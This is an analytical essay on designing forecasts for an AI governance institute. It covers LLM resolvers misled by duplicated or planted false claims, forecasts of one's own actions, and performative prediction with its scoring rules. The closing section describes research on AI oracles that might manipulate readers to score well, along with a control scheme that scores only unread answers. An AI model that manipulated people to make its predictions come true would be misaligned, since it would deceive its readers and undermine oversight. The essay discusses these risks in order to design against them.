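Their mistakes matter for a project like the template. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that did most of the resolving, found no reports that the US Treasury had added at least five names connected with Venezuela to its sanctions lists, and wrongly answered that it had not. A small developer's change of incident form is even less likely to make the news. Gemini 3 Pro also tended to rely on search-result snippets without checking whether the question allowed those sources.

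Using several models may improve accuracy only slightly. Kota gave three models from different developers the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.42% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 83.43% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time, but the models often made the same mistake because they had the same search results. When the models debated their answers, accuracy fell to about 76%, partly because some models abandoned correct answers when a confident model disagreed.

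Agreement among the models was still useful for deciding which questions needed a person. All three agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.87% of those. An institute could let models settle cases like these and send the rest to a human resolver.

Disputed cases are harder to assess because they may have no agreed answer to compare with. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best one matched the final vote in 89.58% of them. This figure measures agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong. The models were much worse at predicting disputes from a question's wording. The best was right 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the institute can't rely on a model to find the ambiguities in its criteria beforehand.

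The institute could mislead an automated resolver without meaning to. Suppose its website has a page headed "Our adopters" with twelve company logos, but seven of them belong to companies that only attended a webinar. The resolver's search returns this page, two news articles that repeat the number and a wiki entry that cites one of the articles, so the resolver reports that it found twelve adopters in four sources that match.

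Metales and colleagues tested this kind of error with false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims as true when shown one report of each, and 90% when shown three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% with three copies, but none once the researchers added a note that the copies came from one wire story. When the three reports had different wording, Gemini accepted all the claims, and a note that they were rewrites of one story only lowered this to 36%.

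These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more careful. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that AI search agents endorsed planted claims in 0% to 31.4% of cases, depending on the model, and that several different-looking sources misled them more than a single source repeated.

In a test with real news articles, showing the language model phi4 only one report from each chain of copies cut the share of copied false claims it accepted from at least 57% to 9%. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. When the copies were reworded and included extra invented details, phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims.

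A list of admissible sources is safer than a list of banned ones. If the institute only told the resolver to ignore its website, the resolver could still use the two news articles and the wiki entry. For adoptions, the criteria could accept only a document published by the developer or a regulator, or a written reply from the developer. Since Gemini 3 Pro didn't reliably check whether sources were admissible, a person should still open the document for each adopter before the result becomes final.

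A predictor can also mislead a resolver by publishing too little. If the institute had forecast a 10% chance of success, it could take down its page of adopters and stop announcing new ones. A model that found no reports of adoption might then resolve the question as "no" even if seven developers were using the template. To prevent this, the resolver could ask every developer on a list that the institute fixed at the start whether they use the template.

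## Forecasts of the predictor's own decisions and work

Forecasters can make some predictions come true by doing what they predicted. Suppose the institute is writing a guide to filling in its template, and it announces, "We will release the guide by 30 June 2027. Probability: 90%." The forecast is falsifiable, and the institute's website is the right place to check it. But the institute decides whether to release the guide, so a correct forecast mainly shows that it did what it intended to do.

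A funder forecasting that it will renew a grant is in the same position, and so is a company forecasting that it will adopt a safety policy. The template's exclusion clause would rule out all such forecasts, because only an excluded party could make them true. They can still be useful, for example to a developer that needs to know whether the guide will be ready in time to train its staff next summer.

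### Plans, promises and forecasts

"We will release the guide by June" could be a plan, a promise or a forecast. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which could come from a student who expects to fail or from one who means to. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, told the two apart by how the speaker would justify the sentence. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly distinguishes a player who predicts losing a match, based on evidence such as the opponent's skill, from one who decides to lose, based on reasons for losing such as saving strength.

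The institute might plan the guide because developers keep asking how to answer the template's ninth question. That is a good reason to write it, but it doesn't show that the staff will finish by June. If three of the institute's last five guides came out late, that would be evidence that this one will be late too.

Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. A forecaster's job is closer to the detective's, but a predictor who controls the event can treat the forecast as a shopping list. If the institute forecasts twelve policy briefs for the year and has published eleven by mid-December, it can write another one.

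A promise creates an obligation to somebody else. The AI company leaders who agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month will owe the government an explanation if they miss the deadline. In that case, a journalist who had given them a 90% chance of meeting it would have no such obligation, but would get a Brier score of 0.81 for the forecast.

| | What supports it | What should happen if events turn out differently | What it is good for |
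|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reasons for doing the work | The institute changes the work or the plan | Organising staff and money |
| Promise | The institute's word | The institute explains itself and makes up for the failure | Letting others rely on the institute |
| Forecast | Evidence about what will happen | The institute accepts the bad score and learns from it | Helping others judge the odds |

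The differences between a plan, a promise and a forecast matter most when the institute has a good reason to change its mind. Suppose a regulator announces in May that it will publish its own guide, and the institute drops the project. The institute can change its plan at once, but it should ask its funder to release it from any promise. Its 90% forecast gets a score of 0.81, even though dropping the guide was the right decision.

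### Open Philanthropy's record

Before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy published a detailed review of its own forecasts. By March 2022 its staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants and scored 743 of them, 382 as true and 361 as false. Prieto reports a mean Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. With the formula in the review, the score breaks down like this:

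0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

The 0.250 measures how uncertain the events were, given that about half of them happened. The 0.004 is a small penalty for imperfect calibration. The 0.037 rewards giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, and would have been 0.25 with perfect foresight. The staff were well calibrated, but much less able to tell which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that the staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes and would probably have needed much more time to do better.

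They did worst when they were most confident. Only five of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. Eight is a small sample, but Prieto's method gives a 90% credible interval of about 34% to 83% for the true success rate, so they were probably overconfident. Of the 41 predictions they made with confidence above 80% and up to 90%, 34 came true, about as many as they expected.

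Some of the predictions were partly about the funder itself. One sample reads "[80% chance that] we will want to renew" the grant. The funder will know whether it wants to renew, but that is hard for anyone else to check. Wanting to renew is also a poor measure of the grantee's work. A funder may want to renew a disappointing grant because it likes the team, or drop a successful one because its priorities have changed. Another sample gives a 75% chance that "an expert we trust" will rate a grantee's work as "very good" after two years, which lets the funder choose the expert after the work is finished.

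A prediction about a grantee can leave just as much room for judgment. One was that an animal-welfare group would play "a lead role" in securing more than 20 new global commitments to cage-free eggs by the end of 2019. Anyone can count the commitments, but several groups may have campaigned for the same one, and each may believe it led. A better criterion would be that at least ten of the companies' announcements name the group.

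Staff usually scored their own predictions because they were also the grantee's main contacts. When a grant came up for renewal, the investigator typically scored the old predictions while writing the case for a new grant. Someone who had forecast an 80% chance of wanting to renew could therefore recommend the renewal and mark the forecast as correct at the same time. Prieto warns that staff may also have chosen easy events to predict without realising it.

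Many results are also missing. Of the 1,345 predictions ready for scoring, 487 (36%) had no score yet, often because the grant was still active and might be renewed. Staff had marked another 115 as "not assessed". Some of these were too vague or would have taken too long to check. Others depended on a condition that never occurred or a grant the funder never made. A further 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever score them as false.

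The review doesn't separate forecasts of the funder's own decisions from forecasts of what grantees would do, so it can't show which were more accurate. Open Philanthropy planned to publish findings from its internal forecasting only occasionally. Coefficient Giving said in 2026 that its grantmakers still make such predictions, but it appears to have released no newer accuracy figures.

### When the predictor never does the work

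GiveWell's record is more informative about predictors who forecast their own work. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. Events that GiveWell thought unlikely happened slightly more often than it expected, and events it thought likely happened slightly less often. For instance, among events given a 10% to 20% chance, the average forecast was 17% and 25% of the events happened.

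GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it couldn't settle. In January 2022 it made a grant for chlorine dispensers, which make water safe to drink, and gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the programme's cost-effectiveness at "equal to or greater than 6x to 8x" that of giving people cash. The wording is unclear, because an estimate of 7x would meet the lower figure but not the higher one. The ambiguity never mattered, because by April 2023 GiveWell didn't have enough new data and hadn't updated its estimate.

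GiveWell chose to check the forecast whenever it finished the analysis. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to learn from the forecast, but risky as a general rule, because the predictor can choose when to look. Counting the forecast as false instead would give it a score of 0.36 without any evidence about the water programme. It would also let a pessimist who had given the event a 10% chance get an excellent score of 0.01 by never doing the analysis. Cancelling the forecast would let an optimist who expects bad news avoid a bad score, also by never doing the analysis.

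Even a finished analysis may later change. GiveWell has since begun to publish "lookbacks", which compare past grants with its original expectations. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, it found an error in one of its impact estimates twelve days after publication, then reviewed both lookbacks and corrected them. The correction might have changed the result of a forecast that depended on the original estimate. The criteria should therefore specify which version of an analysis counts, such as the one on the website 60 days after first publication.

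GiveWell also concluded that it and the organisations it works with are often too optimistic about timelines. GiveWell had more control than anyone else over the date of its cost-effectiveness analysis, but it couldn't use that control to produce the missing data.

Predictors also change their minds. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February 2026, the funder said it was closing its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than it had originally announced. An outsider who had treated the original announcement as a reliable forecast would have been wrong, even though the funder alone decided how many grants to make.

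### Giving a probability to one's own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether people can sensibly assign a probability to a choice while they are still making it. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn think they can't. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases one argument on bets.

Suppose the institute's director is deciding whether to release the guide, slightly prefers to release it, and can buy a bet that pays $100 if she does. If the decision were somebody else's and she thought release was 70% likely, she should pay no more than $70. Because the decision is hers, she would pay $99, since she can then release the guide and collect the $100. She would pay any other price below $100 for the same reason, so we can't infer from the price she accepts how likely she thought release was.

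If the price measured her probability, she would have to be certain that she will release the guide. In Levi's view, she would then no longer see withholding it as a real option, leaving no alternatives to which a theory of rational choice could apply.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between probabilities and betting prices. He is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he might lie awake in a panic until 5 a.m. The bet would change the event, so the price he'd pay for it wouldn't measure the confidence he had before. He sees no reason why the same can't be true of a choice.

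Spohn also argues, in a passage Hájek quotes, that to choose well the director needs to know what would follow from releasing the guide and how much she would like those results, but not how likely she is to release it. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use such probabilities, and that the main purpose of a probability is to express uncertainty, whether or not it helps anyone decide. In his example, someone is torn between two job offers. If one university adds $10,000 to the salary, that person will naturally think they are more likely to accept its offer, even though they haven't decided yet.

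The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Levi claims only that people's probabilities for their own choices are useless while they deliberate, not that having them is contradictory, and he allows people to predict their choices at other times. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, compare a deliberating person to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still spinning. The board may have a record of the old arrival time, but travellers should wait for the new one. Similarly, the director may remember that she thought release 70% likely this morning, but whether that still counts as her probability is largely a question of terminology.

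Both sides can therefore accept an institute publishing a forecast in January about a decision its board will make in March. They disagree about forecasts made during the board meeting itself, and even there Hájek thinks the objection looks especially weak for groups. A board member can surely guess how the vote will go before it happens.

Hieronymi adds that a person still has to make a decision even after it has been confidently predicted. She describes someone who trusts a friend's prediction that she will adopt a child but still has to work through her reasons before she decides. Similarly, the board can learn what it will probably do from a 95% forecast by the institute's staff, but it still has to decide whether the guide is worth releasing.

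Whichever side is right, the director can get a perfect Brier score by forecasting the release at 100% and then releasing the guide, but she doesn't fully control whether it is released. Levi assumes that once someone chooses an option, it happens, and sets aside the worry of another philosopher, Wlodek Rabinowicz, that a person might take the bet and then fail to act. That worry is serious for an institute. If the board has a 90% chance of approving the guide in March, and the staff then have a 75% chance of finishing by June, the chance of release is 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%. The philosophers disagree only about the 90%. The 75% is an ordinary forecast about staff, illness and other work, and GiveWell's experience suggests that predictors tend to be too optimistic about it.

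### Public forecasts as commitments

People sometimes publish forecasts about their own work because doing so makes them more likely to finish. Hieronymi's paper discusses Professor Procrastinate, a familiar character in philosophy, who has good reasons to write a review but predicts that he won't. One way out is a side bet that gives him more to lose if he doesn't write it. A published forecast can serve as such a bet for the institute, which will look unreliable if the guide doesn't appear in June.

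The evidence that this works is thin. *One's Future Behavior as a Domain of Calibration*, a blog post, describes about a year and a half of weekly forecasts of the author's own tasks. The author believes the habit led to achieving more goals, but admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and the forecasts were private. Because a high probability might raise motivation and a low one might become an excuse not to do the task, the author hides the numbers until the end of the week. An institute that publishes its forecast to put pressure on itself is using the forecast to influence its own behavior, so it shouldn't also present the result as proof of good forecasting.

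The pressure can also lead the institute to make the wrong decision. The blogger once planned to join a library, but dropped the idea after finding that membership cost more than expected. The blogger usually leaves such cases out of the score, which is harmless in a private spreadsheet. An institute that has published a 90% forecast loses more by being wrong, and might release an unfinished guide on 30 June just to make the forecast come true.

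Pessimistic forecasts have a different danger, which is that the predictor can use them as an excuse to break a promise. Hieronymi discusses the philosopher Stephen White's character Pierre, who expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, so he does it now, while he can benefit. Suppose the institute has promised to interview small developers before it finishes the guide, but gives itself only a 20% chance of doing so. It might then argue that the interviews won't happen anyway and spend the money on something else. An institute that doubts it can keep a promise can instead hire help or promise less, just as Professor Procrastinate can do better by turning down the review.

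*The Promising Puzzle* starts from the plausible thought that people should promise only what they rationally believe they will do. This would rule out many important promises that people may well break, such as a promise to quit smoking. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that such promises can be rational because, when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. In an interview, 3:AM's *evidence agency and bad faith*, he also rejects promising only to try, saying that a promise to try to be faithful would sound hollow to a partner.

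Marušić may be right about what the director can believe, but a developer waiting for the guide doesn't have the director's reasons for that belief and needs the evidence. The institute can sincerely promise the guide for June and also publish that three of its last five guides were late. This would help the developer more than a promise to try, or a 90% forecast that is really a statement of ambition.

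### Separating the work from its results

The simplest remedy is to list the predictor's outputs as commitments and give probabilities only for outcomes. Otherwise, easy forecasts about the predictor's own work can hide poor ones about everything else. Suppose the institute makes ten forecasts at 95% that it will publish its next ten monthly briefs, and ten at 50% about what regulators will do. It publishes every brief, so its average score on those forecasts is 0.0025. Its average score on the regulator forecasts is 0.25, which is no better than guessing. The overall average is about 0.126, which looks better than the 0.150 that Prieto gives for the Metaculus community in 2022.

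If an outcome depends on an output, the forecast can be conditional on it. Suppose the guide includes a scale for rating how severe an incident was. The institute could write:

> We commit to releasing the guide by 30 June 2027, with all fourteen questions in the template covered. If we are late, we will publish the reason by 31 July. We forecast that if we release the guide by 30 June 2027, there is a 40% probability that at least three more developers will rate the severity of incidents in their published reports by 30 June 2028. If we miss the deadline, the forecast is void, and we will list it as void in our published record.

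The requirement to cover all fourteen questions stops the institute from posting a two-page draft on the last day. The forecast counts severity ratings regardless of who designed the scale, so the institute can compare the forecast with a baseline.

The institute could use the void rule to discard forecasts that look likely to fail, by not doing the work they depend on. Suppose it makes ten conditional forecasts at 60%, and six would come true if it did all the work. Its average score would be 0.24. If it can predict which four would fail and skips the work for those, the average improves to 0.16. Setting a deadline for the work long before the outcome makes this harder, because the institute has to decide while it still knows little about the result. Publishing a list of void forecasts also helps, because readers will notice if four out of ten are void.

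An additional forecast without the condition closes the loophole. Suppose an outsider gives the institute a 75% chance of releasing the guide on time. If three more developers have a 40% chance of rating severity with the guide and a 20% chance without it, the overall probability is

0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 35%.

This forecast is scored whether or not the guide comes out. It is also more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many companies will rate severity in 2028 and doesn't care why.

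If a forecast depends on the predictor's own analysis, the criteria should include a substitute for that analysis in case the predictor doesn't do it. For the water dispensers, GiveWell could have written that if its own estimate wasn't ready by October 2023, an outside economist would make one from the latest available data. A small institute that can't afford this could choose a simpler measure that somebody else already publishes. If neither is possible, it should cancel the forecast on a fixed date and report that it never did the analysis.

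A funder can replace the forecast "We will want to renew" with a published rule, such as "We will renew the grant if the grantee meets three of its four milestones and our budget for this area has not fallen." The rule is a commitment, and the funder can then forecast how many milestones the grantee will meet. A company that plans to adopt a safety policy can commit to a date and forecast whether two competitors will adopt a similar policy within a year.

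Predictors should still forecast some of their own work. Writing down forecasts about its own analyses helped GiveWell discover that its timelines were too optimistic. The institute could ask each staff member for a private estimate of when the guide will be ready, compare the estimates with the actual date and use the results to set its next deadline. It should keep these estimates separate from its public record, and preferably someone who isn't working on the guide should collect them.

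## Forecasts that change the outcome by being published

The compliance officer might have picked another form if the institute had published 20% instead of 70%. The chance of success therefore depended partly on the published number, and an accurate forecast would have had to allow for her reaction.

Let p be the published probability and f(p) the true chance of the event once p is public. If readers ignore the forecast, f(p) is the same for every p. Suppose instead that

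f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p.

Publishing 70% then makes the true chance 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 47.5%, so the forecast is 22.5 points too high. Publishing 20% makes it 35%, so the forecast is 15 points too low. The only forecast that is still accurate after people react to it is the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.25p, which is p = 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.40. This is called a fixed point.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem "performative prediction". The name comes from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues on models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

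### Why an accurate forecast usually exists

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published price forecast can be accurate even if suppliers change how much they produce in response to it. If an accurate private forecast is possible, an accurate public one exists too, as long as the price stays within finite limits and responds continuously to the forecast. "Continuously" means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the price jump.

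The proof is short for a single probability. Because f(p) is itself a probability, the gap f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. If f is continuous, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to several quantities at once.

Herbert Simon applied the same theorem to elections in 1954. A published poll can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate's share of the vote is 42% plus a fifth of the share the pollster publishes. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 52%, and if the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 52.4%. The forecast matches the result only if the pollster publishes 52.5%.

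The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this number. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that forecasters would need to know how people form their expectations, including how much they will believe the forecast. The institute has one template and no record of how developers react to its forecasts, so it can only guess whether f(p) rises by 25 points or by 5 as p goes from 0 to 1.

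Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, an accurate public forecast is possible even when an accurate private one isn't. If every developer were a tracker like the compliance officer, the institute could announce either success or failure and be right, but its accuracy would show only that developers trusted it.

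### When no number is accurate

If the true probability of an event jumps as the published forecast changes, there may be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once published. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives an example that resembles Covid-19 policy. An outbreak has an 80% chance if the government does nothing and a 25% chance if it intervenes, and it intervenes whenever the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 25%, and any other forecast makes it 80%, so no published forecast can be correct.

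The state senator who might act on the institute's warning about near misses could create the same problem. Suppose the chance that no state will require reports of near misses is 80% if she does nothing and 25% if she proposes an amendment, and she proposes one only if the forecast is above 50%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 50% makes the true chance 25% and any other makes it 80%. Real people usually react more gradually, which makes an accurate forecast possible again. If her chance of acting rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45% to 1 at a forecast of 55%, the accurate forecast is about 50.4%. But it is of little practical use, because publishing 49% instead would make the true chance 58%. The institute would have to know her reaction almost perfectly to get the forecast right.

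Harel gives other cases where continuity fails. In a town with ten voters, a candidate can get 20% or 30% of the vote but never 25%, so the fixed point may be a result that can't happen. Newspapers round forecasts, so readers react to 43% whether the calculation gave 42.9% or 43.1%. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as very different prices.

The objection about whole votes matters if the institute forecasts the number of adopters, but not if it forecasts a probability, since an event can have a 25% chance even if a vote share can't be 25%. Rounding to whole percentages does little harm when readers react mildly. Thresholds are a more serious problem, since journalists and officials may well treat 51% as "likely" and 49% as "unlikely".

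Some people may also want the forecast to fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins where one player has to show their coin first, but thought the problem had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, giving the example of wheat growers who produce less than a government economist predicted, at some cost to themselves, to discredit the economist and get a price cap raised. An AI company that disliked the institute could similarly delay adopting the template until January 2028.

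Even ordinary continuity may not be enough for more complicated forecasts. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

There can also be too many fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance of a run becomes

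f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so the newspaper's forecast would be accurate at 10%, 60% or 90%. Which one it published would largely determine whether the bank survives.

The forecast of 60% is also unstable. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the true chance is 47.6%. If it then corrects its forecast to 47.6%, the true chance falls further. Repeated corrections lower the forecast towards 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70%, repeated corrections raise the forecast towards 90%.

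In the template example, repeated correction leads towards 40% from any first guess. Starting from 70%, the institute would calculate 47.5%, then about 41.9%, then 40.5%. It can do these calculations before publishing anything, provided it has a good estimate of f. Oesterheld and colleagues show that correction leads to a fixed point only under certain conditions, one of which is that f isn't too steep.

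### Why the accurate forecast may not score best

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best expected score for reporting what they believe, but only if they can't affect the outcome. If publication changes the outcome, a forecaster may get a better score by publishing an inaccurate number.

The event happens with probability f(p), which gives a Brier score of (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². Writing f for f(p), the expected score is

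f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p² = f − 2pf + p².

The same expression equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when f is 50%. A forecaster who can push f away from 50% may gain more from the second term than they lose on the first.

With f = 0.3 + 0.25p, the expected score becomes

0.3 − 0.35p + 0.5p².

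Its slope, −0.35 + p, is zero at p = 0.35. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 35%, although the true chance is then 38.75%. The expected score is 0.23875, slightly better (lower) than the 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 40%.

Now suppose readers react twice as strongly, so that f = 0.2 + 0.5p. The fixed point is still 0.40, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. But the p² terms cancel, and the expected score is

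0.2 + 0.1p.

This is lowest at p = 0. The forecaster does best by declaring the event impossible, which cuts its true chance to 20%.

| Published forecast | True chance if f = 0.3 + 0.25p | Expected score | True chance if f = 0.2 + 0.5p | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 | 20% | 0.200 |
| 35% | 38.75% | 0.239 | 37.5% | 0.235 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 | 40% | 0.240 |
| 70% | 47.5% | 0.300 | 55% | 0.270 |

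Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, derived a general formula for reactions of this kind. If the fixed point is p* and the slope of f is a, with a below 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is

p* + a(2p* − 1) / (2 − 4a),

or the nearest possible probability if that falls outside 0 to 1. Fixed points above 50% push the forecast up instead of down. For a project with a fixed point of 70% and a slope of 0.25, the best forecast is 80%, with a true chance of 72.5%. The hopeful institute and the forecaster who cares only about the score would then exaggerate in the same direction.

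The problem is worse in the bank run example. Forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the score gives an honest newspaper no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank. A dishonest newspaper can get a better score than either by announcing that a run is certain. The true chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the expected score is 0.054.

### How large the errors can be

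With a Brier score and a smooth f, the size of the error follows a simple rule. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero shows that, at any best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

p − f(p) = (slope of f) × (p − 0.5).

For the forecast of 35%, this gives 0.25 × (−0.15) = −0.0375, which is the gap between 35% and 38.75%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for a yes-or-no event, if f never moves more than L points for each point of change in p, the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most L times its distance from 50%. So if L is at most 0.1, the error can't be more than five percentage points.

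They also prove that, for any smooth enough proper scoring rule and under fairly mild assumptions about f, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In practice, though, the gain from publishing a forecast that isn't a fixed point may be tiny. Publishing 35% instead of 40% improves the expected score by 0.00125, and the institute would need thousands of similar forecasts to notice the difference. With a slope of 0.5, the gain is 0.04, which matters much more.

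The researchers also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions to the forecast. They measured the error as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the five forecast probabilities and the true ones. Across 948 completed runs, the average error was 0.100 and the median was 0.076. Overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount gives an error of about 0.1. The simulated forecasts influenced outcomes much more than an institute's newsletter probably would, so these averages are not estimates for AI governance.

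For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on how steep f is can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the error below any given level. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule guaranteeing very small errors must have penalties that vary enormously, which they compare to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. These rules still reward the forecaster for choosing the highest or lowest fixed point when there are several.

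Even this repair fails when there are three or more possible outcomes. No proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows roughly in proportion to that influence. An institute that forecasts whether Congress will pass a strong AI law, a weak one or none would have this problem.

Chan suggests paying forecasters a fixed salary and penalising them if an audit finds that they misreported. The fixed salary removes the reward for making events predictable, but the audit has to detect when the published number differs from the accurate one. An auditor who could do that reliably would have little need for the forecaster.

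### Forecasting from the step in between

A forecast often influences the outcome through a visible step, such as a government's decision to intervene. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends a separate forecast for each form that step could take. In the outbreak example, the forecaster would publish 80% if the government does nothing and 25% if it intervenes. Both forecasts can be accurate, however the government reacts to them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it forecasts temperatures separately for different emissions scenarios.

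The institute could rewrite its warning about near misses in this way:

> There is an 80% chance that no state will require reporting of near misses by the end of 2027 if no state legislator proposes such a requirement by 1 July 2027, and a 25% chance if one does.

The senator can now act on the warning without making it wrong.

The method works only if the forecast influences the outcome entirely through the named step. If AI companies also read the warning and lobby against the amendment, the 25% may be too low. The step and the outcome also must not share another cause, such as a serious AI incident that prompts both an amendment and the votes to pass it. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may be hard to justify in practice.

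Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive to misreport. A forecaster can still use a false forecast to steer people away from the option that is harder to predict, as in Hudson's intensive-care example.

Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. One applies when the decision-maker picks the option that looks best. The forecaster can get a small bonus for accuracy on top of a share in the project's success, the incentive Oesterheld and Conitzer studied. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, so that no forecaster would steer the decision-maker to a worse option to earn it. With the bonus, the forecaster also reports the best option's probability accurately, which the share alone doesn't guarantee.

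The other remedy is to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and remove this from the score. It requires several outcomes under the same conditions. Suppose the institute tells twenty similar developers that each has a 40% chance of adopting the template, and nine of them (45%) adopt it. The corrected score is

(0.45 − 0.40)² − (0.45 × 0.55) / 19 ≈ −0.011.

A single result can be negative, but the average is zero for accurate forecasts and positive for inaccurate ones. With f = 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecaster who published 0% would expect a result of 0.04, so the accurate forecast, 40%, becomes the best one to publish. The formula assumes that the developers decide independently, which is doubtful if many of them are trackers. The formula also doesn't work for a single law in a single Congress.

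### Keeping the forecast from people who might react

A simpler remedy is to hide the number until the outcome is known. The institute could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast instead of leaving the forecast with a third party. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. The institute would publish the string in January 2027 and the text in January 2028. Anyone could then run the function on the text and check that the institute hadn't changed its forecast.

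The text must include a long random string that the institute also keeps secret. Otherwise anyone could discover the forecast by hashing the sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 until one result matched the published hash. The institute must also publish a numbered list of all its sealed forecasts and open every one, so that it can't seal forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% and reveal only the best one.

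Sealing the forecast removes most of its usefulness, since a regulator deciding in 2027 whether to recommend the template would learn nothing from a string of characters. Publishing the question without the number may still have some influence, because readers can infer that somebody expects the template to matter. Sealing also doesn't stop the institute's own staff from working to make the forecast come true.

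The institute could compromise by delaying release. If most developers choose their forms for the coming year by October, it could publish its forecast in November, when few of them can still react but the result isn't known yet. Alternatively, it could make only short-range forecasts. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters in 2021 who chose horizons too short for new public-health measures to have much effect. Both options have a similar drawback, since the forecast comes too late to help anyone decide what to do.

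The institute could also show the forecast to a random half of its forty developers and compare how many in each half adopt the template. Of these methods, only this one measures how much the forecast changes behavior. But the sample is as small as it was for the director's visits, and one forwarded email could spoil the comparison. The result would also not quite apply to full publication, because a tracker who knows that only half the industry has seen a forecast has less reason to follow it.

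Finally, the institute can publish two probabilities:

> We think the chance of success would have been 35% if we had kept this forecast private. Now that we have published it, we think the chance is 40%.

This takes little effort and shows readers how much influence the institute thinks it has. But nobody can score the 35% baseline, so an institute that wanted to look modest could safely claim that publication made no difference.

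### Scoring only forecasts that nobody has read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody reads. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and they worry that a capable one might choose answers that manipulate readers. In their design, chance occasionally hides an answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. People read the other answers, but the oracle gets no reward for those, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers.

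The drawback is that the forecasts people read predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read the forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company. With training, the network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

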